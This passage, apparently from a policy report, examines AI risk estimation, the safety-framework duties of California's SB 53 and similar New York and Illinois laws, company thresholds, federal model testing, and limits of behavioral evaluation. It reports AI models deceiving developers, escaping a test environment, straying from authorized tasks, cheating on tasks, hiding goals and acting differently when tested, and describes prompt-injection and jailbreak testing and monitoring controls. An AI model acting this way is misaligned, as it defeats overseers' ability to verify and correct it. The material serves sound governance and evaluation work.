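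A Bayesian network can represent defenses and steps that depend on each other, but its probability tables grow quickly. An effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders changing tactics in response to attackers, who then adapt.

### Where the estimates fail

Small errors in the estimate for each step multiply when the estimates are combined. If the experts in the payments example could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction on each of the three steps, the true rate could be anywhere from one success every 400 years to about one every six years.

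Most current models treat the errors as independent, which makes both extremes look unlikely in a simulation. Jackson and colleagues say this assumption is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection, so experts who underestimate one ability may well underestimate the other. The generators in the flood can also fail together, but engineers can inspect the plant to see what might disable both.

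Nobody can properly check the answers either, because the AI catastrophes in question have not happened. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of past floods. The baseline may also disappear, since there will be fewer recent attacks without AI to compare against as attackers adopt it. Researchers may have to run experiments with volunteers instead. These warnings came out of a workshop with 22 experts, and Murray helped write the paper, so they don't come only from opponents of risk modeling.

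The most serious problem for a legal limit is coverage, meaning whether a risk estimate includes all the ways a system could cause harm. Engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail because its parts are known, though they miss some. A general-purpose model has a vast range of uses, and an attacker can choose one the analysts overlooked. Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may therefore produce only a lower bound on the total risk.

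A lower bound can still be useful. Even if two risk models give different estimates of the total damage, the same safeguard may reduce it most in both. If a regulator had set a tolerable probability of harm, a credible lower bound above it would be grounds to act. An estimate below that limit would not show that the AI model was safe, because the scenarios left out of the estimate could account for most of the danger.

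## Who sets the safety thresholds under the state laws?

The developers set the thresholds. Each of the three state laws requires a large frontier developer to choose its own capability thresholds, describe them in a published safety framework, and follow that framework. The developer decides which abilities count as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them.

### What the framework has to cover

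The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics. The framework must describe how the developer approaches:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practices into the framework
2. defining and assessing the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
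4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
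9. making sure its own staff carry all this out
10. managing catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including a model getting around human oversight

SB 53 allows several tiers of thresholds but doesn't specify where any of them should be. Suppose two companies test whether a model can guide beginners through a dangerous laboratory procedure. One sets its threshold at 50% of beginners succeeding, and the other sets it at 90%. A model that helps 70% of beginners succeed crosses only the first company's threshold, and both companies can comply with the law. The law also doesn't forbid releasing a model that has crossed a threshold. The company must describe how it applies safeguards, but it chooses those safeguards itself.

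In its findings, the legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory and standardizes the ten topics, but what companies write about each topic can differ a great deal. For example, a company could probably meet the requirement to describe its approach to outside testing by promising to hire evaluators only when it sees a need.

The other main publication is the transparency report. In it, a large developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what other steps it took under its framework. The company can put this in a system card, the technical document that developers usually release with a new model. The report can come out at the same time as the model, so the public may not see the results until the model is already available.

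Companies may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company could plausibly redact the exact score at which it considers a model dangerous, for instance if attackers could learn from the score which tests matter.

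A large developer separately sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of risks from internal use. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

### How a promise becomes a duty

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counts twelve that have done so and six that have not. A company that broke its framework mainly risked damage to its reputation.

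Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its framework also faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a framework includes this sentence: "We will not release a model that scores above 60% on our virology test until an outside team has spent two weeks attacking its safeguards." If the company releases such a model after only one week of attacks, it has broken the law, and an official can establish that from the test score and the dates of the outside team's work.

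Suppose the framework had instead read, "We may commission outside testing where appropriate." It is hard to imagine a release that would violate that. The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less, or to promise it more vaguely. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" in most frameworks, even for decisions as important as pausing development. They acknowledge that detailed commitments can expose a company to liability, but argue that this is part of accountability.

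### How a company can change its promise

Under SB 53, a large developer can change its framework between yearly reviews. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require anyone to approve the change, and it gives no official the power to reject a weak justification.

SB 53 seems to let a company raise a threshold and release a model before publishing the change. For example, a company that finds on June 1 that its new model is over a threshold could raise the threshold on June 2, release the model on June 3, and have until July 2 to publish the new framework. But leaving the old framework online in the meantime could amount to a misleading statement about compliance, which the law forbids. A cautious company would therefore publish the change before releasing the model.

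Companies were revising their thresholds before SB 53 applied. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 left out. Grok 4, which xAI released a month earlier, had scored above the draft's thresholds for hacking. Under SB 53, a company could still remove thresholds from its published framework, but it would have to explain why.

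That is a modest improvement. The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell whether a change was a sensible revision or a weakening. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors' models, so if one releases a more dangerous model, the others can relax their standards without changing their written commitments.

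### What New York and Illinois add

New York requires a developer to cover the same ten topics as California does, but the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. This difference could matter if a framework has very little detail, but the developer still sets its own thresholds.

The New York State Legislature also created an office within the Department of Financial Services and authorized it to write rules. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, and may require developers to send it their frameworks. It could perhaps require companies to publish the test scores behind their thresholds. It would be harder for the office to set the thresholds itself, because its rules must implement a statute that leaves that decision to the companies.

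The engrossed Illinois bill (the amended version that a chamber passed) requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Researchers could then compare results across models more easily, if the companies had run comparable tests. The yearly outside audit in Illinois does not require the auditor to decide whether a threshold is set at the right level.

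Both states bar a large developer from operating a frontier model there unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, but no safety information.

Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as a de facto national compliance standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states. That description fits the paperwork requirements, but no national standard defines how much help with a biological weapon is too much.

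### One danger, three companies

OpenAI's legal framework is a separate document from its better-known internal policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is the one it designates as its framework under SB 53. It sorts models into three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:

- Tier 1: The model offers little beyond public information or a search engine, or gives experts minor help.
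- Tier 2: The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with a basic relevant technical background, enabling that person to create a known biological or chemical threat.
- Tier 3: The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment.

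"Counterfactual" here means compared with what the person could have done with the tools available in 2021. That year is the only number in the Tier 2 definition. Elsewhere the framework repeats the statute's figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but it refers to 50 fatalities, while the statute also counts serious injuries.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used similar wording. The table compares OpenAI's Tier 2 with the nearest equivalents in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 2.2, May 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 2, February 2025). Both companies have since revised these documents.

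| Company | Who gets help | How much help | With what | Number for "too much" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2026 | A person with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful", compared with 2021 tools | Creating known biological or chemical threats | None |
| Anthropic, 2025 | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | "Significant" | Making or obtaining, and deploying, such weapons | None |
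| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Someone with few resources | "Significant", leading to a "substantial" increase in ability | Causing mass casualties | None |

All three thresholds are expressed in words and require judgment to apply. In a hypothetical trial, 100 beginners attempt a harmless stand-in for a dangerous procedure using tools available in 2021, and another 100 attempt it with an AI model. Five people in the first group succeed, compared with 12 in the second. The model has more than doubled the success rate, but 88 people who used it still failed. Evaluators could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as meaningful help.

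Before deployment, OpenAI first runs tests with numerical performance levels set in advance. If a model meets one of these levels, it may have reached a new tier. The framework doesn't give the levels or name the tests. OpenAI describes the tests as proxies. Some can help rule out that a model has crossed a threshold but can't establish that it has. The company then weighs other evidence, such as expert red-teaming, and reaches what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

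This is a reasonable way to use imperfect tests. But an outsider who had the scores still could not tell whether a model had reached the threshold, so it does not meet the basic requirement of a measurable standard. It is also not a limit like the head-injury score of 700 for cars, because a model that reaches Tier 2 can still go on sale, provided OpenAI judges that its safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "acceptable levels". The framework does not define "acceptable" with a number either.

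The framework is even less developed for other dangers. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as using a model to interfere in elections. It describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those related to AI improving itself.

### Scoring the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the risk-management group SaferAI scored all twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they took from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance, meaning who decides and who checks.

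The study looks for thresholds written as an if-then rule. A company should first state the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It should then choose two measurable indicators, one of danger and one of how well its safeguards work. If the danger indicator reaches a set level, the safeguard indicator must reach a matching level, or the company pauses. The company should also explain why those paired levels keep the risk below the stated maximum.

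Each criterion gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention the matter, 50% means it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100% means the coverage could hardly be better. Firm commitments score higher than discretionary ones.

| | Overall | Identifying | Analyzing | Treating | Governance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
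| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| Median of twelve companies | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |
| Best score on every criterion combined | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% |

Cohere came last with 8%. The bottom row of the table is for an imaginary company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion. It would score three times the median, so most companies could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices. They would gain least in analyzing risk, the group that includes thresholds, where the imaginary company would score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words like "severe" without a measurable condition.

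A score of 34% does not mean a framework is 34% safe, and the one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI means very little. The benchmark is deliberately aspirational, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop the practices it measures. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The researchers published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can dispute particular ones.

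A bigger problem for judging safety is that the study scores whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. A company could score well by defining a clear threshold that is far too high, or score poorly because it never wrote down its strong internal practices. The ranking also depends on what is scored. Meta came out slightly ahead of Google DeepMind here, at 21% to 20%, while another scorecard that looked beyond the frameworks gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that finished third with 24%.

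Some of the documents in the study are now out of date. Anthropic replaced the version of its policy that the study scored in February 2026. It had also published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, but the study used the older policy because it was more comprehensive. If a company's legal framework is less comprehensive than its voluntary one, the study's score may overstate what the state can enforce.

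### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first potential test of SB 53's framework duty came about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the release as the company's first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity.

"High" is a level in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's internal policy at the time. According to Fortune (2026), the policy rules out releasing a model rated High without safeguards in place. OpenAI had safeguards against people misusing the model for hacking, including automated monitoring and restricted access to its advanced abilities. The argument was about different safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

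The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the High cybersecurity rating triggered those safeguards too, and that OpenAI appeared not to have implemented them before the release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the policy, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said the safeguards were necessary only when high hacking ability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and it believed the model lacked that autonomy.

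The two sides therefore disagreed about both the rule and the facts. On the rule, OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous. When OpenAI rewrote the policy in 2025, AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that a High rating in cybersecurity would "probably" require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. That outside reading favors the Midas Project's, but the "probably" suggests that the text was not entirely clear even before anyone had a stake in its meaning.

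To assess whether its model had long-range autonomy, OpenAI relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its internal Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked it, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even on OpenAI's reading, the duty depended on long-range autonomy, which nobody knew how to measure well.

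OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that cannot act alone for long has fewer chances to do damage on its own. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI put its clarification in the safety report for the model that needed it instead of amending its framework and publishing the reason, which is an easy way to fix an unclear promise under SB 53. A court might have to decide whether the clarification explained the old rule or changed it.

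SB 53 protects statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time, which would help OpenAI if it were accused of misleading the public. The law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so a sincere misreading might not excuse OpenAI, though it could well reduce the penalty.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. On February 10, the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The accusation had produced no official finding by then. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law only requires developers to adopt a plan of their choice, be honest about it, and change it when necessary.

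OpenAI published its separate legal framework three and a half months later. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices beyond what the law requires. In the new document, OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards but does not tie particular safeguards to particular tiers, so the document lacks the promise at the center of the Codex dispute. Breaking that promise today might not violate the framework that SB 53 enforces, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

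### When a company's own standards bind

Company thresholds can still change what a company does. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded from tests of a coming model, Astra, that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the level above High. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the conclusion the next day. The company paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

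OpenAI acted because tests could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, even though the threshold was stated in words and the evidence was incomplete. A vague threshold constrains a company more under this rule, because doubt counts in favor of caution. The new legal framework describes this as OpenAI's past practice rather than a standing requirement.

That month OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules after its agents broke out of their test environment, and it asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

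In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

This is good evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a valuable product because of its own safety tests, but weaker evidence that the state laws work. SB 53 requires thresholds for a model's capabilities, and OpenAI's legal framework contains no pass mark for alignment tests. If OpenAI had decided that the same results were good enough, an outsider would have had no published number to prove it wrong.

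## Does any US rule say how a model must be tested?

No US rule now in force specifies how developers must test frontier models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 came closest. It required developers of models above its compute threshold to report their red-team test results to the government. It also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that writes federal technical standards and measurement methods, 270 days to produce guidelines for running such tests.

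Once those guidelines existed, companies would have reported results from tests that followed them. Until then, they had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on a few named dangers, including help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and a model copying itself. The order did not require this red-teaming, so a company that had done none would have had no results to report.

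NIST finished a general guide to the risks of generative AI in July 2024, but it suggests actions and sets no test. NIST's closest document to a testing guide for the most capable models covers the risk of deliberate misuse. It was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. *Guidelines* (2024), a list kept by the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that then tested AI models, gives March 15 as the deadline for comments on the second draft, almost eight weeks after the revocation.

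The duty to report ended with the order, but much of the work survived. NIST cited the misuse draft in new guidance a year later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced the institute in 2025 and kept its August 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*.

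### Voluntary tests and draft guidance

CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Developers may also hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none. These versions are useful because evaluators learn little from a model that refuses every dangerous request about what it could do for someone who got around the refusals.

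The center's name changed again, from CAISI to CAISSI, after President Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence". *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (Dinner, 2026) covers the change at NASA. Most of the center's published work carries the older name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's job as making voluntary agreements and leading unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. The classified hacking benchmark in the June 2026 executive order is a separate program.

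NIST's main guidance on testing is NIST AI 800-2, a January 2026 draft on automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a computer can grade. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the draft as a step toward "voluntary adoption" of consistent practices in three stages: choosing what to measure, running the test, and reporting the results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should document whether a benchmark measures the ability they care about or only a proxy for it. They should also report a margin of error.

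An evaluator could follow all of this and still choose its own tasks. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, a NIST draft from August 2026, leaves even more open. It sets out a four-stage method for designing a test to suit an organization's own goals. That flexibility makes sense because NIST's guidance has to cover everything from chatbots to statistical models, but two organizations could follow the method and produce tests that can't be compared.

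Some newer work more directly addresses the dangers in the state laws. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark that should help agencies judge a model's risk in chemistry. It is the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft guide to measuring uplift, meaning how much more people can do with a model than without it. It opened for comment in November, and comments close on February 22, 2027.

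The companies' thresholds for biological weapons describe uplift in words like "meaningful" and "significant", so an agreed way to measure it would help a great deal. But uplift is hard to measure. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners who run uplift studies as randomized trials, and found methodological problems at every stage. One emerging solution is a shared library of standard tasks, which would let different teams run the same trial.

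CAISI's tests could matter to vendors that want to sell to the federal government. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluations of AI for USAi, a federal platform that gives agencies access to AI tools. NIST cannot make a developer run a test, although bills in Congress would give it new powers.

### One federal evaluation in full

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good example of what the government can already measure. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so CAISI could test it without an agreement with the company. CAISI ran the model on its own cloud servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and checked the setup by first reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores.

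CAISI then ran nine capability benchmarks covering hacking, software, science and mathematics. In ExploitBench, the model receives a flawed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. Across 41 flaws, it earns points for up to 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running any code the attacker wants.

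CTF-Archive consists of 285 hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, the model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. FrontierScience and GPQA Diamond contain difficult science questions. The table gives five of the nine results, in percent, for GLM-5.2, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
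| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 57.2 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 3.0 | 70.5 ± 2.7 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| FrontierScience | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 79.0 ± 2.9 | 83.0 ± 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.9 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 92.9 ± 1.8 |

The figures after ± are standard errors, which measure how much a score could vary by chance. Doubling them gives a rough 95% range. GLM-5.2's lead over Opus 4.8 on GPQA Diamond is small enough to be due to chance, but its deficit on ExploitBench is far too large for that. All four models scored 95% or more on the three mathematics benchmarks, so those tests are no longer useful for comparing them.

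To combine the results, CAISI uses a method from school exams called item response theory. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the method looks for the values that best explain who solved what:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores models' ability on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, it scored that model at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older.

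The remaining tests covered security and safeguards. CAISI hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents that the model had to read while working as an assistant. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also ran an automated search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones.

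GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get around refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks without an openly malicious purpose. A regulator who saw only one of these tests would misjudge how cautious the model is. The model also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did, though the biology test did not check whether the answers were right.

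Anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals altogether, so CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it.

The report measures a quantity and gives a detailed procedure for most of its tests, but it sets no limit. CAISI calls the results on safeguards and security "mixed" and ranks GLM-5.2 against other models, but doesn't decide whether its hacking ability is acceptable. The scores have no legal consequences.

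### Descriptions without a protocol

The state laws attach penalties to a company's statements and promises about testing, but let the company choose the tests. None specifies a benchmark, a number of runs or a margin of error.

Suppose two large developers test similar models on virology problems. The first lets its model search the internet and try each problem ten times, counts the best attempt, and reports 80%. The second allows one attempt per problem without tools and reports 45%. Both have summarized an assessment and its results, as California requires. A reader might conclude that the second model is much safer, even though the test setup could explain the whole difference.

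NIST's guidance could become relevant through the requirement that a safety framework describe how the developer uses national standards. A finished NIST protocol would be an obvious standard to address, and a company that ignored it would at least need to explain why. But a company could probably meet the requirement by describing its approach, even if it adopted very little of the protocol.

Other countries have not settled how a model must be tested either. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, covers only automated evaluations, which often use a language model as the grader. Automated evaluations are one part of a broad field that is still changing quickly.

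### What a usable protocol must fix

To make test results comparable, a law would have to specify at least the tasks, the tools and effort the model may use, the number of runs, the margin of error, and who runs the test.

The choice of tasks can change the ranking. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro matched American models about two months old. CAISI put it about eight months behind, using benchmarks it had committed to before seeing the results, including some that are not public. Private tasks are harder for a developer to train on, by accident or on purpose. But outsiders cannot check them for mistakes, so a regulator would need someone trustworthy to hold them. NIST has started a program that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

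Test scores also depend on tools and effort. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems to fix, CAISI tends to report lower scores than other evaluators do. CAISI thinks this is likely due to differences in the instructions, the software around the model and the amount of text it may process. If a model scored 100% with a setup adapted to it and 70% with a standard one, it could be above or below a legal threshold of 80%, depending on the setup.

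Both scores would be legitimate. The standard setup is better for comparing models because every model gets the same conditions. The adapted setup gives a score closer to the model's best, which matters more in a test for dangerous abilities because a determined attacker would adapt the setup too.

Smaller choices also change scores. GLM-5.2 did 5–10% worse on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. CAISI capped the text DeepSeek could process at a million weighted tokens per task on two benchmarks and half that on a third. Tests also need a rule on internet access, because NIST found in transcripts of an earlier hacking test that GPT-5 had solved some challenges by finding the answers online.

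The number of runs matters because a model can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends running each task several times. The researchers, who ran 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs, used five runs per task. An average score of 70% doesn't distinguish a model that always solves the same 70 tasks out of 100 from one that solves a different 70 each time.

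Tests for dangerous abilities should realistically assume repeated attempts. A model that succeeds at a harmful task 10% of the time looks weak in a single run, but an attacker who can try 20 times has about an 88% chance of at least one success. The protocol therefore has to specify whether the score is the average result or the best result across many attempts.

The margin of error depends mostly on the number of tasks. If a model solves 60% of 200 independent tasks, the standard error is:

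√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points

The 95% range runs from about 53% to 67%. If the legal limit were 65%, a law would need a rule for deciding whether this model passes. It could require the whole range to be below the limit, which favors safety, or only the score, which favors the developer.

Ruling out rare failures takes far more trials. A model that behaves well in 30 independent trials could still misbehave in almost one trial in ten. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. Testing alone is therefore unlikely to establish the very low probabilities that nuclear regulators use.

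The margin of error also depends on which kind of accuracy is being estimated. NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on one fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. A law about real-world danger would need the second, which is more uncertain because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that range.

The DeepSeek comparison is a reason to have an outsider run the test. A developer knows its model better and may get better performance from it, but it also picks which results to publish. A sensible compromise would be to have the developer help with the setup and someone else choose the tasks and score the results.

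### What a behavior score predicts

These examples mostly measure ability. Evaluators can also measure how a model tends to behave, as CAISI did when it counted how often GLM-5.2 refused malicious requests. They could measure cheating the same way. For example, a tester could run AI agents through 25 scenarios, hundreds of times each, and find that one model cheated on its task in 1% of runs and another in 60%.

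A gap that large would be very unlikely to be due to chance, and a legislature could in principle write a limit such as 5% into law.

The 1% is much harder to interpret outside the 25 scenarios. The everyday rate will be lower if the scenarios make cheating unusually tempting, and higher if the model behaves better when it suspects a test. Cheating on a task is also very different from helping to kill 50 people. Someone would have to show that models with low scores cause serious harm less often, as engineers partly did for crash tests when they linked a dummy's head acceleration to injuries in people.

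NIST warns that people often claim a broad ability when the benchmark measured something narrower, and that they generalize some results without justification. The Princeton University researchers found that an agent may cope with a technical fault but fail when someone rewords the request. They also found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability barely improved.

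Testing in more realistic conditions helps. In a NIST pilot that Amironesei, Godil and colleagues describe, five organizations submitted seven AI applications for three levels of testing: model tests, red-teaming, and field testing. A score would be more believable if the results agreed across the levels. But evaluators can't field-test whether a model helps real attackers build a biological weapon, so they have to use harmless stand-ins for the most serious dangers.

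A legal limit would also give developers a strong reason to train for the test. If the 25 scenarios were fixed and public, a model could learn to behave well in those and nowhere else. Regulators could replace the scenarios regularly, but scores from different years would then be harder to compare.

### When the model can recognize the test

AI models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, and may act differently when they do. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that, for this reason, behavioral tests cannot verify some safety claims, however well designed the tests are.

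Their argument concerns claims that something is absent, such as a hidden goal in a model. A model that hides its goal throughout the test leaves the same record as one that never had the goal. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If models with a hidden goal pass just as reliably as models without one, a pass leaves the chance at 5%. Passing a test that catches half of the models with hidden goals would lower it to about 2.6%.

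Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioral tests work well for narrower claims, such as whether a model has an ability or shows a demographic bias. Passing a test proves that the model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the evaluator may have set the test up poorly or the model may have held back. This directly affects the state laws, since "our model is below the threshold" is also a claim that the model lacks an ability.

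The paper reviews 21 laws, policies and other instruments and compares the access each one seems to assume with the access outside evaluators usually get. It puts California's SB 53 in the worst category, which is too harsh in places. The paper lists civil penalties among the things legislators dropped after SB 1047, but SB 53 includes them. SB 53 also requires companies to describe and assess risks, not to prove that a model has no hidden goals. The problem arises when a company, or a reader of its report, treats clean test results as that proof.

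One reply is that aviation and medicine also rely on imperfect tests, which engineers combine into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Seth and Sankarapu answer that physics and chemistry limit how those products can fail, while AI has no comparable limits yet. Their answer seems right for hidden goals but less convincing for specific abilities, where repeated testing by skilled teams can make a dangerous surprise less likely.

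Another response is to control what the model can do, for example by limiting its permissions and monitoring its actions, instead of trying to verify the model's goals. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as a complement to verification, since it limits the risk only while the controls hold. It has a practical advantage for regulators because a red team can attack the controls and count how often they fail.

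They propose looking inside the model. A linear probe is a simple statistical tool that looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies deception. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms where deception is rare. If ten of 10,000 responses were deceptive, the probe would catch nearly all ten but also flag about 100 honest ones.

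They suggest a voluntary pilot with three kinds of internal evidence:

1. a probe that reaches a set accuracy on examples the developer has not seen
2. an experiment that disables the parts of the model apparently responsible for a behavior, to see whether the behavior changes by a set amount
3. a comparison showing that the relevant pattern appeared during safety training

An independent body would set the minimum values before the test. An outside verifier would repeat the work on secure hardware within a fixed computing budget, and publish the result even if it failed. This proposal has more elements of a measurable standard than any provision in the state laws.

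Critics think these methods are too immature, and that a probe can produce reproducible results without identifying what drives the behavior. Seth and Sankarapu say the strongest objection to their plan is that it could replace one fragile kind of evidence with another. They hope agreement among the three methods will reduce this risk, but concede that using all three is not yet practical for the largest models. If the pilot failed, they would want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

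### Making the claims repeatable

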